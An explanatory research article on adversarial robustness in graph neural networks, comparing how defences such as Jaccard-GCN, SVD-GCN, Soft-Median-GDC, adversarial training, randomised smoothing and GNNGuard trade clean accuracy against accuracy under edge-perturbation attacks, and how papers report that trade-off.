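# Robustness and Clean Accuracy in Defences for Graph Neural Networks: How the Trade-off Is Reported and Whether It Holds

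## What do clean accuracy and attacked accuracy measure on a graph?

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are linked, such as papers that cite other papers or accounts that follow other accounts. It is often used for node classification, in which only some of the items (nodes) have a class label and the model predicts the other labels from the nodes' features and the links (edges) between them. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) showed that a few deliberate changes to a graph can make a GNN misclassify a chosen node. The paper gives spammers on social networks and fraudsters who manipulate online reviews as examples of people with a reason to make such changes.

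Researchers have since proposed dozens of defences, which they judge by two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of test nodes that the model classifies correctly on the unchanged graph, and attacked accuracy is the share it classifies correctly after an attack. A defence can raise attacked accuracy and lower clean accuracy, and researchers disagree about whether raising one has to lower the other.

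### From a citation network to a prediction

Cora, a citation network, is a standard test graph in this field. Its 2,708 nodes are papers, its 5,429 edges are citation links, and each paper's label is one of seven subjects. Each paper's features are 1,433 numbers that record which words occur in it. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the features of every paper and all the citations, but only 20 labels per subject, 140 in all. They tested how well it predicted the subjects of 1,000 other papers.

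Their model, the graph convolutional network (GCN), is the standard undefended GNN with which researchers compare defences. Each layer does the same thing at every node. It multiplies the feature vectors of the node and of its neighbours by a matrix of learned weights, $W$. It adds up the results, with a smaller weight for each neighbour the more neighbours the two nodes have, so that the sum behaves like an average. Then it applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. For a node $i$ with $d_i$ neighbours, collected in the set $N(i)$:

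$$h_i' = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in N(i) \cup \{i\}} \frac{h_j W}{\sqrt{(d_i+1)(d_j+1)}}\Big)$$

Kipf and Welling used two such layers. The second produces one score per subject, and the subject with the highest score is the prediction. After two rounds of averaging, a paper's predicted subject depends on papers up to two citations away, so an attacker can change the prediction without altering the paper's own citations.

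Averaging helps because papers mostly cite papers on their own subject. The tendency for edges to join nodes of the same class is called homophily, and the opposite tendency is heterophily. *Is Homophily a Necessity for Graph Neural Networks?* (Ma, Shah and colleagues, 2021) measures homophily as the fraction of edges whose two ends share a label, and calls a graph highly homophilous when that fraction is roughly a half or more.

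The gain is easy to calculate when there are only two classes, as in *Beyond Fixed Depth* (2025). If a node averages its own features with those of $d$ neighbours, the random variation in the features falls by a factor of $d+1$. But the distance between the average features of the two classes shrinks as well, by the factor

$$\alpha = \frac{1 + d^{+} - d^{-}}{d+1}$$

where $d^{+}$ neighbours belong to the node's own class and $d^{-}$ to the other. The classes are easier to tell apart the larger the squared distance is relative to the variation, so one round of averaging multiplies the quality of the features by $\alpha^2(d+1)$. For a paper with five neighbours, four of them on its own subject, the multiplier is about 2.7. Now suppose that an attacker adds two citations to papers of the other class. $\alpha$ drops from 2/3 to 1/4 and the multiplier to 0.5, which makes the averaged features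 a worse guide than the paper's own words.

A GCN can still work well on a heterophilous graph. In the same formula, $\alpha^2$ is also large when nearly all of a node's neighbours belong to the other class, and it approaches zero only when the neighbours are split almost evenly between the classes. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that a GCN can classify well if nodes of the same class have similar mixes of neighbours and those mixes differ between classes. They tested this on Chameleon and Squirrel, two graphs in which fewer than a quarter of the edges join nodes of the same class, and the GCN did far better than a model that ignored the edges.

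That edge-blind model is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), an ordinary neural network whose only input is the node's own features, so changes to the edges cannot affect it. It also lacks the accuracy that the edges would add, and this amount varies a good deal from graph to graph.

| Graph | GCN accuracy (%) | MLP accuracy (%) | Gap (points) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.5 | 55.1 | 26.4 | Kipf and Welling |
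| CiteSeer | 70.3 | 46.5 | 23.8 | Kipf and Welling |
| PubMed | 79.0 | 71.4 | 7.6 | Kipf and Welling |
| Chameleon | 68.0 | 48.1 | 19.9 | Ma and colleagues |
| Squirrel | 54.5 | 31.7 | 22.8 | Ma and colleagues |

An attack that lowers a GCN's accuracy by more than this gap leaves it less accurate than an MLP, which doesn't use the graph. On PubMed, another citation network, the gap is less than eight points. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats any guarantee against edge changes as trivial if it falls below an MLP's accuracy. An MLP is immune to edge changes but not to falsified training labels. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024), it is less robust to falsified labels than the GNNs, and it is also the least accurate model when there is no attack.

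### What the attacker may change

Formally, a graph is a pair $(A, X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere, and $X$ holds the features. The attacker replaces $A$ with a perturbed matrix $\tilde A$ from a permitted set. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, use the most common definition of that set:

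$$\Phi(A) = \{\tilde A : \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta\}$$

The double bars count the entries that differ, and $\Delta$ is the budget, the largest number of edges that the attacker may add or remove. The factor of two is there because an undirected edge fills two entries of the matrix. Within this set the attacker looks for the graph on which the model $f$ makes the most errors over the test nodes $T$, whose true labels are $y_v$:

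$$\max_{\tilde A \in \Phi(A)} \; \frac{1}{|T|} \sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde A, X)_v \ne y_v\big]$$

Trying every graph is infeasible. Cora has about 3.7 million pairs of nodes, so a budget of just five changes allows more than $10^{30}$ graphs. Practical attacks use approximate searches. Some change one edge at a time, choosing whichever seems to do the most harm. Others let the entries of the matrix take values between 0 and 1, follow the gradient of a smooth measure of error, and convert the result back into whole edges.

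Attacked accuracy depends on how many edges the attacker may change around each node, as well as on the overall budget. On Cora-ML, a related citation network, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while most nodes have fewer than three neighbours. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, point out that such an attacker can replace the whole neighbourhood of many nodes. They add a local budget, which on most graphs limits changes to half of each node's edges. Their undefended GCN classified 72.0% of test nodes correctly on the unchanged CiteSeer graph. With an overall budget of 25% of the test nodes' edges, its accuracy fell to 38.0% without the local limit and to 45.3% with it.

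Attacks also differ in whether they change the graph after the model has trained on it (evasion) or before (poisoning). Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, measured both kinds by attacking a trained model and then retraining it on the same perturbed graph. When Nettack (the attack of Zügner and colleagues) changed one edge per target on Cora, a GCN misclassified 29.6% of the targets before retraining and 33.5% after it.

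Those percentages refer to selected nodes. A global attack uses one perturbed graph to lower accuracy over the whole test set, whereas a local attack targets one node at a time, with a fresh budget for each. Ngo and colleagues chose only targets that the model had classified correctly, so clean accuracy on the targets was 100% by construction. Subtracting accuracy under a local attack from clean accuracy on the full test set is therefore not meaningful.

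Attacked accuracy also depends on what the attacker knows. In an adaptive attack, the attacker fully knows the defence and designs the attack around it. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes perturbations against another model, usually an undefended GCN, and then uses them against the defence. Zügner and colleagues found that their perturbations carried over to other models, but a defence can resist transferred perturbations and still have weaknesses of its own.

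The last distinction is whether the test nodes are already in the graph during training, without their labels (transductive, as on Cora), or are added only afterwards (inductive). Evasion results are hard to interpret in the transductive setting because, as Gosch and colleagues showed in 2023, a defence could store the clean training graph and swap it back in at test time. Attacked accuracy would then equal clean accuracy for any attack budget, even though the model had learned nothing about resisting attacks on new data. Zügner and colleagues had already argued that poisoning is the more realistic threat in this setting, since the model has to be trained on a graph that may already have been attacked.

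### Two measurements and one unknown

With the attack in place, the two accuracies are simple averages. If $\tilde A_{\text{att}}$ is the graph that a particular attack produced within the budget $\Delta$, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(A, X)_v = y_v\big]$$

$$\text{attacked accuracy} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{v \in T} \mathbf{1}\big[f(\tilde A_{\text{att}}, X)_v = y_v\big]$$

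Under poisoning, the $f$ in the second line is the model retrained on $\tilde A_{\text{att}}$.

Clean accuracy is a direct measurement, subject to the usual sampling error. Attacked accuracy is an estimate of worst-case accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any graph in $\Phi(A)$. An attack finds one graph that lowers accuracy, but its search may miss a worse one. Attacked accuracy is therefore an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

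A bound from the other side needs a certificate: a proof that no permitted change alters the model's prediction for a given node. Certified accuracy is the share of test nodes whose predictions are both correct and proven stable. For the same model and the same permitted changes,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{worst-case accuracy} \;\le\; \text{attacked accuracy}$$

Gosch and colleagues (2026) developed one kind of certificate for graphs that relies on voting. It divides the edges into groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each group, and takes the majority prediction. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it changes at most one vote. Suppose 35 of 50 models vote for one subject and 14 for the runner-up. Ten changed edges can at worst bring the count to 25 against 24, so the prediction is safe against any ten edge changes, including those made before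 training.

The gap between the bounds can be wide. On Cora-ML, with a budget of 12 changes to node features, the method in *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) proved fewer than 55% of the nodes robust and about a quarter not robust, and could not decide the rest.

Part of the slack arises because many certificates are computed separately for each node, which in effect lets the attacker choose a different perturbed graph for every node. In a real global attack, the attacker must choose a single graph for all nodes. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) treats this case separately as collective robustness.

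A certificate may also describe a different classifier from the one under attack. Gosch and colleagues (2023) used randomised smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and takes the majority prediction. Their GCN had a clean accuracy of 72.0% on CiteSeer, but the accuracy of the majority vote built on it was only 38.3% on the unchanged graph, and 1.7% with a guarantee against three added edges. That 1.7% is a lower bound for the vote and does not show how the plain GCN would perform under attack.

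Robustness cannot be computed exactly for most models of practical size. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025), in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*, note that deciding whether a node's prediction is robust is NP-complete, even for a fixed GNN, so the running time of every known exact method can grow explosively with the size of the problem. They report that existing verification tools handle only very small networks, of about three layers. The tool in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) also slows down notably when many edges are open to change. A survey from June 2026, *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, still describes certified approaches as covering only restricted kinds of attack and modest budgets. Most papers on defences therefore report an attacked accuracy, and the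 reader has to judge how hard the attacker tried.

### What a defence changes

Mujkanovic and colleagues sorted 49 published defences by which part of the process they alter. Some clean the graph before or during training, for instance by deleting edges between nodes with dissimilar features. Others change how the model combines neighbours, giving suspicious ones less weight or replacing the average with something closer to a median. A third group changes the training itself, such as by using graphs that an attacker has already perturbed.

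A defence has a clean accuracy and an attacked or certified accuracy, and the evidence on how the two move together is mixed. *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (2025) uses a voting certificate in which using more subgraphs increases the number of changes the guarantee covers but lowers clean accuracy. Yet when Mujkanovic and colleagues compared different defences under strong attacks on Cora-ML, the models with higher clean accuracy tended to be more robust. Both findings can be true, since one comes from varying a single setting of one defence and the other from comparing separate designs. The dispute is over whether robustness on a graph necessarily lowers clean accuracy or does so only in particular defences.

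## Why do defences lose accuracy on an unperturbed graph?

A defence works the same way on clean graphs as on attacked ones. A filter for suspicious edges removes some from a clean graph too, and a model that gives unusual neighbours less weight does so even when they are genuine. Clean accuracy can also fall because training against attacks makes a model rely less on edges, or because the defence deliberately adds noise to the graph. The drop in accuracy varies with the graph and the settings, and sometimes there is none.

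### Filters delete genuine edges

A small calculation shows why losing genuine edges matters. Suppose there are two classes, and a node receives whichever class most of its neighbours belong to. Each neighbour shares the node's class with probability 0.8, independently of the others. That is realistic for Cora-ML, where Mujkanovic and colleagues counted 80.4% of edges as joining nodes of the same class. With five neighbours, the vote is right when at least three of them share the node's class:

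$$\binom{5}{3}\,0.8^3\,0.2^2 + \binom{5}{4}\,0.8^4\,0.2 + 0.8^5 = 0.942$$

Now an attacker connects the node to two nodes of the other class. A majority vote among the seven neighbours is correct only if at least four of the five genuine ones share the node's class, so the probability of a correct result drops to 73.7%. A filter then removes both added edges, along with two genuine edges chosen without regard to the neighbours' class. A majority vote among the three remaining neighbours is correct 89.6% of the time.

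| Accuracy of the vote (%) | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Five genuine edges, no attack | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| Five genuine edges and two hostile ones | 73.7 | 89.6 |

The filter recovers most of the accuracy lost to the attack. When there is no attack, it also deletes two genuine edges, which lowers accuracy by 4.6 points. With the filter on, accuracy is the same whether or not the graph is attacked, so someone who looked only at the drop under attack would conclude that the filter was perfect.

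This model is a simplification, because a GCN also uses the node's own features, a paper's neighbours are not independent of each other, and a real filter misses some hostile edges. The loss of accuracy also grows as the number of neighbours falls. For example, accuracy drops from 89.6% to 80% for a node that loses two of its three neighbours. The average node has only 4.1 neighbours in the version of Cora-ML that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, and 3.5 in their version of CiteSeer, so accuracy depends heavily on which genuine edges a filter removes.

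Jaccard-GCN chooses edges by comparing the features of the two nodes they join. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data*, noticed that attacks add edges more often than they remove them, and that the added edges tend to join nodes with different features. For two papers $u$ and $v$, the Jaccard similarity is the number of words that occur in both, divided by the number that occur in at least one:

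$$J_{u,v} = \frac{M_{11}}{M_{01} + M_{10} + M_{11}}$$

Here $M_{11}$ counts the words that the two papers share, and $M_{01}$ and $M_{10}$ count those that occur in only one. In one example from Wu and colleagues, Nettack attacked a paper in Cora-ML that had three neighbours. It removed the edge to a neighbour with a similarity of 0.113 and added edges to two papers that shared no words with the target. Wu and colleagues describe the removed neighbour as similar to the target, although the two papers had only about a ninth of their words in common. Genuine neighbours can have such low scores that a filter has difficulty separating their edges from adversarial ones.

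Before settling on a filter, Wu and colleagues let a GCN learn a weight for every edge. This changed the model's prediction for an attacked node from the wrong class, with a confidence of 0.998, to the right one, with a confidence of 0.912. Most edges between dissimilar nodes ended up with low weights. The filter gets a similar effect with less computation by making one pass over the edges before training and deleting those between nodes whose similarity is at or below a threshold.

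Wu and colleagues set the threshold at zero, so they deleted only edges between papers with no words in common. Clean accuracy barely changed, going from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on CiteSeer. Wu and colleagues excluded runs with unusually low accuracy from these averages because the results varied so much.

SVD-GCN uses only the edges, so it also works on graphs without features. Its designers observed, according to *DeepRobust* (2020), the paper on a software library of attacks and defences, that Nettack mainly changes the small singular values of the adjacency matrix. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple patterns, and each singular value gives the strength of one pattern. SVD-GCN keeps the $r$ strongest patterns and discards the rest:

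$$A = U \Sigma V^\top \;\approx\; A_r = U_r \Sigma_r V_r^\top$$

A five-node graph shows how this damages clean data. Three nodes all link to each other, and the other two link only to each other. The largest singular value, 2, comes from the triangle, and the other four are all 1. If $r = 1$, each edge of the triangle shrinks from 1 to 2/3, and each of its nodes gains a link of strength 2/3 to itself. The edge between the other two nodes is as genuine as the rest, but it disappears because it isn't part of the strongest pattern.

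Something similar happens on real graphs, where Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the strongest patterns usually centre on a few nodes. The approximation therefore preserves edges at those nodes fairly well and weakens many edges elsewhere. *DefenseVGAE* (2020), which proposes a different way of cleaning graphs, had already reported that SVD-GCN does not always do well on clean data.

GOOD-AT learns to detect hostile edges from examples. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*, first train an ordinary GCN on the clean graph. They then attack it several times, using a method that produces a different set of edges on each run. For each attacked graph, they train a detector, a small neural network that learns to separate the attack's edges from the original ones. The detector takes as input the features of an edge's two nodes and the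 GCN's output for both. At test time, they delete every edge that any detector flags and run the GCN on the remaining graph.

Deleting every edge that any detector flags could remove many genuine edges. If each of 20 detectors wrongly flagged 1% of genuine edges, and their mistakes were independent, together they would delete $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or 18%, of the genuine edges. In practice the detectors probably make many of the same mistakes, so the total would be lower. Li and colleagues found no sign that accuracy falls as detectors are added. On the clean Cora graph, it was 84.5% with five detectors and 85.3% with 20.

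But that experiment was transductive, so the edges around the test nodes were in the graph during training. They served as examples of genuine edges, which made detection easier than it would have been with new nodes. Lee and Park (2025), in *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, withheld the test nodes during training, and all three filters were less accurate on clean graphs than an undefended GCN.

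| Clean accuracy (%) and difference from the GCN (points) | CiteSeer | PubMed | OGB-arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 71.5 | 75.1 | 70.8 |
| Jaccard-GCN | 69.8 (−1.7) | 74.3 (−0.8) | 67.6 (−3.2) |
| SVD-GCN | 66.7 (−4.8) | 70.7 (−4.4) | out of memory |
| GOOD-AT | 68.1 (−3.4) | 73.0 (−2.1) | out of memory |

OGB-arXiv is a citation network of 169,343 papers. Its papers have numerical features instead of lists of words, so word overlap is a less natural measure of similarity. Wu and colleagues had themselves suggested a different kind of similarity for such graphs.

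Lee and Park tested these filters as baselines for their own filter and reported no margins of error. The CiteSeer test set has only about 211 nodes, so Jaccard-GCN's loss of 1.7 points is fewer than four nodes per run. SVD-GCN's losses are less likely to be due to chance, since they are more than four points on both graphs and PubMed's test set is about nine times larger. Wu and colleagues measured almost no loss of accuracy for Jaccard-GCN. The difference may come from a different threshold, from the withheld nodes or from the smaller number of labels (20 per class, against a tenth of all nodes).

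### Robust aggregation discards information

Soft-Median-GDC limits how far any one neighbour can shift the result, which an ordinary average does not. If five neighbours have the feature values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100, the average is 22, and an attacker who controls the last neighbour can move it anywhere. The median is 3, and it stays at 3 even if the last value rises to a million.

Statisticians express this through the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of the inputs that an attacker must control to move the result arbitrarily far. For an average of $n$ values it is $1/n$. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021) proves that for the Soft Median it is

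$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lfloor \frac{n+1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

which means three neighbours out of five, and approaches one half as the neighbourhood grows. An earlier method called the Soft Medoid, from *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation* (2020), also has a breakdown point of one half, the best possible value.

The full defence, which Mujkanovic and colleagues describe in detail, has two steps. The first replaces each node's neighbours with a larger set. A random walk starts at the node, moves along edges, and jumps back to the start with probability 0.15 at each step. Nodes that the walk visits more often get more weight, and the defence keeps only the 64 largest weights. The larger set makes the second step, a median, more effective, because an attacker can easily control half of a node's neighbours when there are only two or three.

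In the second step, the defence takes the weighted median of each feature over this set and measures how far each member is from it. If member $j$ has random-walk weight $a_j$ and lies at distance $c_j$ from the median, its new weight is proportional to

$$a_j \, \exp\!\left(-\frac{c_j}{T\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the number of features. The temperature $T$ is a setting. At a very high temperature the distances hardly matter and the result is an ordinary weighted average. At a very low one, nearly all the weight goes to the member closest to the median.

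The clean cost comes from the information that a median discards. It depends on the order of the values but hardly at all on how far apart they are. When the values are Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the distances help to locate the centre. For $n$ independent values with density $f$ around their median $m$, the variance of the sample median is approximately

$$\frac{1}{4n\,f(m)^2} = \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

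The right-hand side holds for Gaussian values with variance $\sigma^2$, whose density at the centre is $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. The average has a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, which is $2/\pi$, or about 64%, of the median's variance, so the median of 100 neighbours is roughly as precise as the average of 64.

The effect on accuracy can be calculated for two classes whose features have Gaussian noise and differ only by a shift. If averaging the neighbours classifies 94.2% of nodes correctly, taking the median would classify about 89.5% correctly.

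Measured losses are much smaller. In Lee and Park's comparison, Soft-Median-GDC scored 71.7% on CiteSeer, slightly above the GCN. It was 1.2 points below the GCN on PubMed and 0.3 below on OGB-arXiv. The largest gap was on Cora, where the defence scored 77.4% and the GCN scored 79.4%. The spread between runs there was 1.8 points for the defence and 0.7 for the GCN.

Soft weights are part of the explanation, because they let the defence use more of the information than a strict median would. The larger neighbourhood may also make up for some of the loss. The 64% figure assumes that all neighbours come from a single Gaussian distribution, while real neighbourhoods contain nodes of other classes. Suppose the node's own class has an average feature value of 1, the other class has an average of −1, and one neighbour in five belongs to the other class. The average over many neighbours approaches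 0.6. If the noise is small, the median stays close to 1, so it estimates the average of the node's own class better even without an attack.

### Adversarial training can make a model ignore edges

Adversarial training changes the examples from which a model learns. In each round of training, an attack looks for the permitted graph on which the current model does worst, and the model's parameters $\theta$ then change to reduce the error on that graph. In the notation of Gosch and colleagues, with $\ell$ for the error on one training node,

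$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\tilde{\mathcal G} \in \mathcal B(\mathcal G)} \; \sum_{i} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{\mathcal G})_i,\, y_i\big)$$

The set $\mathcal B(\mathcal G)$ contains all the graphs that the attacker may produce, and its size affects what the model learns about edges. For example, when the majority vote described earlier has five genuine neighbours, two hostile edges lower its accuracy to 73.7%, four lower it to 32.8%, and six make it wrong every time. A model trained throughout on attacks with six hostile edges does better if it ignores the neighbours altogether.

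Most GNNs cannot adjust very far in that direction, because the formula for combining neighbours is fixed. Gosch and colleagues therefore studied models in which it is learnable, such as GPRGNN. This model first applies an MLP to each node's own features, which gives a matrix of class scores $H$. It then spreads the scores along the edges:

$$\text{final scores} = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \, \hat A^k H$$

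$\hat A$ is the same rescaled adjacency matrix that a GCN uses, and multiplying by $\hat A^k$ propagates scores over $k$ steps. The weights $\gamma_k$ are learnable, and if only $\gamma_0$ is nonzero, the model is an MLP. The sum of the matrices $\gamma_k \hat A^k$ gives how strongly each node influences every other, so researchers can see directly how much a trained model uses the graph.

Gosch and colleagues drew these influences for the Karate Club graph, a small social network often used as an example. When they set no limit on the changes around each node, adversarial training produced a model that "almost ignores the graph structure". They point out that such a model is very robust to edge changes but not very useful as a GNN. When they set a limit for each node, the trained model was robust and still used the edges.

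A picture of one small graph is weak evidence about other graphs, but the analysis of the learned weights supports the same conclusion. Normally trained GPRGNNs act as low-pass filters, which smooth the scores and keep what neighbours have in common. Adversarial training without per-node limits had the opposite effect, making the models emphasise how a node differs from its neighbours. With per-node limits, the models mostly kept the usual smoothing.

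Adversarial training might harm clean accuracy for two further reasons. Li and colleagues argue that it teaches false associations. Once an attack has replaced most of a node's neighbours, the new neighbourhood may be typical of another class, yet the model is still trained to predict the old label. In a citation graph, that label is arguably still correct, since adding false citations to a paper doesn't change its subject. But the model can only keep predicting the label by relying less on citations, even though they would have helped on a clean graph.

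Lee and Park split the training error into two parts:

$$\mathcal L = \lambda \, \mathcal L_{\text{unaffected}} + (1-\lambda)\, \mathcal L_{\text{affected}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of nodes that the attack does not reach. In a two-layer GCN, an attack reaches every node within two steps of a changed edge, so even a moderate budget can make $\lambda$ small and leave little weight on clean neighbourhoods. Lee and Park suggest that this is why most adversarial training uses small budgets. The formula only divides an average into two groups, so it doesn't prove by itself that accuracy and robustness conflict. They conflict if no single set of parameters does well on both groups, and a model that can adjust how it uses edges may be better able to do well on both.

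The measured loss of accuracy is modest. In Lee and Park's experiments on Cora, adversarial training without per-node limits lowered GPRGNN's accuracy on the clean graph from 81.1% to 79.5%. Both figures have a spread of about two points.

An evaluation can also hide the loss of accuracy. Gosch and colleagues trained a GPRGNN on Cora against a very strong attacker, with the test nodes present during training. They used self-training, in which a first model predicts labels for the unlabelled nodes and the final model also learns from those predictions. The final model behaved like an MLP that had memorised the predicted label for each node's features. Its accuracy was nearly constant however many edges the attacker changed, and it lost no clean accuracy, because the memorised labels came from a model trained on the clean edges. It would have had no memorised labels for nodes added after training.

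### Random noise blurs the graph

Randomised smoothing, the majority vote over randomly altered copies of a graph, adds noise deliberately because its guarantee depends on it. Suppose an attacker adds three edges. Some random copies of the original graph would have contained those edges anyway, so the two graphs' sets of copies overlap. If one class wins by a large enough margin, the small difference between the sets cannot change the winner. More noise increases the overlap and can extend the guarantee to larger attacks, but it also leaves less of the real graph in each copy.

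Gosch and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of the graph, deleting each existing edge with probability 0.6 and adding each missing edge with probability 0.01. Because a sparse graph has far more missing edges than existing ones, even a 1% probability adds many edges. In the version of CiteSeer with 2,110 nodes, the average node has about 3.5 neighbours. In a typical noisy copy, it keeps 1.4 of them and gains about 21 random ones. When a GCN averages over this neighbourhood, the node itself and its original neighbours contribute only about a tenth of the result.

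This explains why smoothing cut the plain GCN's accuracy from 72.0% to 38.3% on an unattacked graph. With the same noise, a normally trained GPRGNN reached 56.2% and Soft-Median-GDC 63.5%. An adversarially trained GPRGNN reached 72.3% when its training attacks had per-node limits and 71.2% when they didn't, in both cases only 1.4 points less than the same model without smoothing. How much accuracy smoothing loses therefore depends heavily on the model. Models that give each edge less influence are probably less sensitive to random edges as well as to adversarial ones. The figures come from three random splits of the data, and most of the standard errors are around ten points. The gap between the plain GCN and the adversarially trained models is large enough to be credible despite these errors, but the order of the models in between is uncertain.

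### When a defence costs nothing or helps

Clean graphs contain misleading edges too. In the CiteSeer graph used by Mujkanovic and colleagues, 26% of edges join papers from different classes, as do 20% in Cora-ML. If a filter deletes mainly these edges, accuracy goes up.

The majority vote illustrates how large the benefit might be. Earlier, the filter deleted two of the five genuine edges without regard to class, and clean accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.6%. Suppose it still deletes two edges, but deletes same-class edges only when there are fewer than two edges to the other class. The remaining vote then fails only when at least four of the original five neighbours belong to the other class, so accuracy rises to 99.3%. No real filter is that precise, because feature similarity is only a rough indication of class. But a filter doesn't have to be very precise to avoid lowering accuracy, and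 Wu and colleagues report that deleting edges between dissimilar nodes in a clean graph does little harm and sometimes improves a prediction.

A defence can also avoid a clean cost by intervening gently. GNNGuard, from Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGUARD*, mostly reduces the weight of suspicious edges. At every layer, it computes the cosine similarity between the current features of a node and those of each neighbour, a measure that is highest when the two feature vectors point in the same direction. It then divides up the weight in proportion to these similarities and reserves a share for the node itself. With $N$ neighbours that have non-zero similarity, the weight of neighbour $v$ for node $u$ is

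$$\alpha_{uv} = \frac{s_{uv}}{\sum_{w} s_{uw}} \cdot \frac{N}{N+1}$$

and the node's own weight is $1/(N+1)$. Take a node whose three neighbours have similarities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In a plain average, the node and its neighbours would each have a weight of 0.25. GNNGuard leaves the node's own weight at 0.25 and gives the neighbours 0.45, 0.225 and 0.075. The least similar neighbour loses most of its influence, but it still contributes something if the defence was wrong to suspect it.

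The method also uses a learned rule to remove the most suspicious edges entirely, and a memory that carries some of each layer's weights over to the next so that the graph doesn't change abruptly between layers. According to Mujkanovic and colleagues, the released code leaves out the learned rule and instead deletes edges whose cosine similarity is below 0.1.

Zhang and Zitnik measured how the defence affects accuracy on clean graphs, because users often cannot tell whether someone has tampered with their graph. They trained five kinds of GNN on four clean graphs, with and without the defence. The table gives their results for the GCN. Their version of OGB-arXiv has about 32,000 nodes, and the disease graph links proteins that interact.

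| Clean graph | GCN (%) | GCN with GNNGuard (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 82.6 | 81.7 | −0.9 |
| CiteSeer | 72.1 | 71.6 | −0.5 |
| OGB-arXiv | 66.7 | 68.3 | +1.6 |
| Disease pathways | 68.2 | 68.1 | −0.1 |

Accuracy rose in 12 of the 20 combinations of model and graph and fell in the other eight. The changes range from −1.4 to +1.6 points and average almost exactly zero. Each figure is the mean of five runs, reported without a margin of error, and the comparison comes from the defence's own designers. Still, such an even mix of gains and losses would be hard to explain if the defence generally reduced accuracy by a substantial amount.

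A defence that changes the graph very little may keep its clean accuracy but stop few attacks. Wu and colleagues lost almost no accuracy when they set Jaccard-GCN's threshold to zero, but an attacker can get past that filter by choosing nodes that share a single word with the target. In Lee and Park's comparison, Jaccard-GCN kept more clean accuracy than the other two filters on both CiteSeer and PubMed, but it was the weakest of the three against attacks transferred from an undefended GCN. With an attack budget of a quarter of the test nodes' edges on PubMed, its accuracy was 46.4%, compared with 68.0% for SVD-GCN and 70.5% for GOOD-AT.

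GOOD-AT beat SVD-GCN in that test and also had higher clean accuracy, by 2.3 points on PubMed. It therefore seems to be better at distinguishing hostile edges from genuine ones, at least when the attack isn't designed to defeat it. How strictly each defence filters can't fully explain the difference.

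## How do papers report the trade-off?

Some papers on defences report clean and attacked accuracy side by side, some combine them into a difference or a score, and some leave out clean accuracy. The same defence can look much better in one format than in another.

### Both accuracies in one table

A common format is a table with a row for each attack budget, starting at 0%. Aslan, Wiesner and colleagues (2025), in *β-GNN*, use it to test a defence that averages the predictions of a GNN and an MLP:

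$$\hat y = \beta\,\hat y_{\text{GNN}} + (1-\beta)\,\hat y_{\text{MLP}}$$

Training sets the weight $\beta$ together with the two models' other parameters. When an attack has made the edges misleading, $\beta$ should fall, so the combined model relies more on the MLP. The table gives some of the reported results on Cora for Metattack, a poisoning attack against the whole graph.

| Edges changed | MLP (%) | GCN (%) | GCN with β-GNN (%) |
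|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 62.3 | 83.6 | 83.2 |
| 10% | 63.5 | 74.8 | 76.7 |
| 20% | 63.3 | 58.7 | 68.6 |

The defence lowers the GCN's accuracy by half a point on the clean graph and raises it by almost ten points under the heaviest attack, where the undefended GCN is less accurate than the MLP. The MLP column varies by about a point only because of chance differences between training runs, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

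The first row is easy to misread when the attack is local. In their Nettack table, Aslan and colleagues test only the target nodes, even at a budget of zero. An undefended GCN on Squirrel therefore has a clean accuracy of 30.6% in that table and 58.4% in the Metattack table. On Chameleon, clean accuracy is higher in the Nettack table, at 78.2% compared with 67.4% for Metattack.

Budgets expressed as percentages also need care, because a defence can lower the percentage just by adding edges. *RGDM* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) defends a graph by adding artificial labelled nodes and edges that connect them to the rest. On CiteSeer, the 785 extra edges lower the share of hostile changes from 25% to about 20.6% without undoing any of them. Wang and colleagues call this a "denominator effect".

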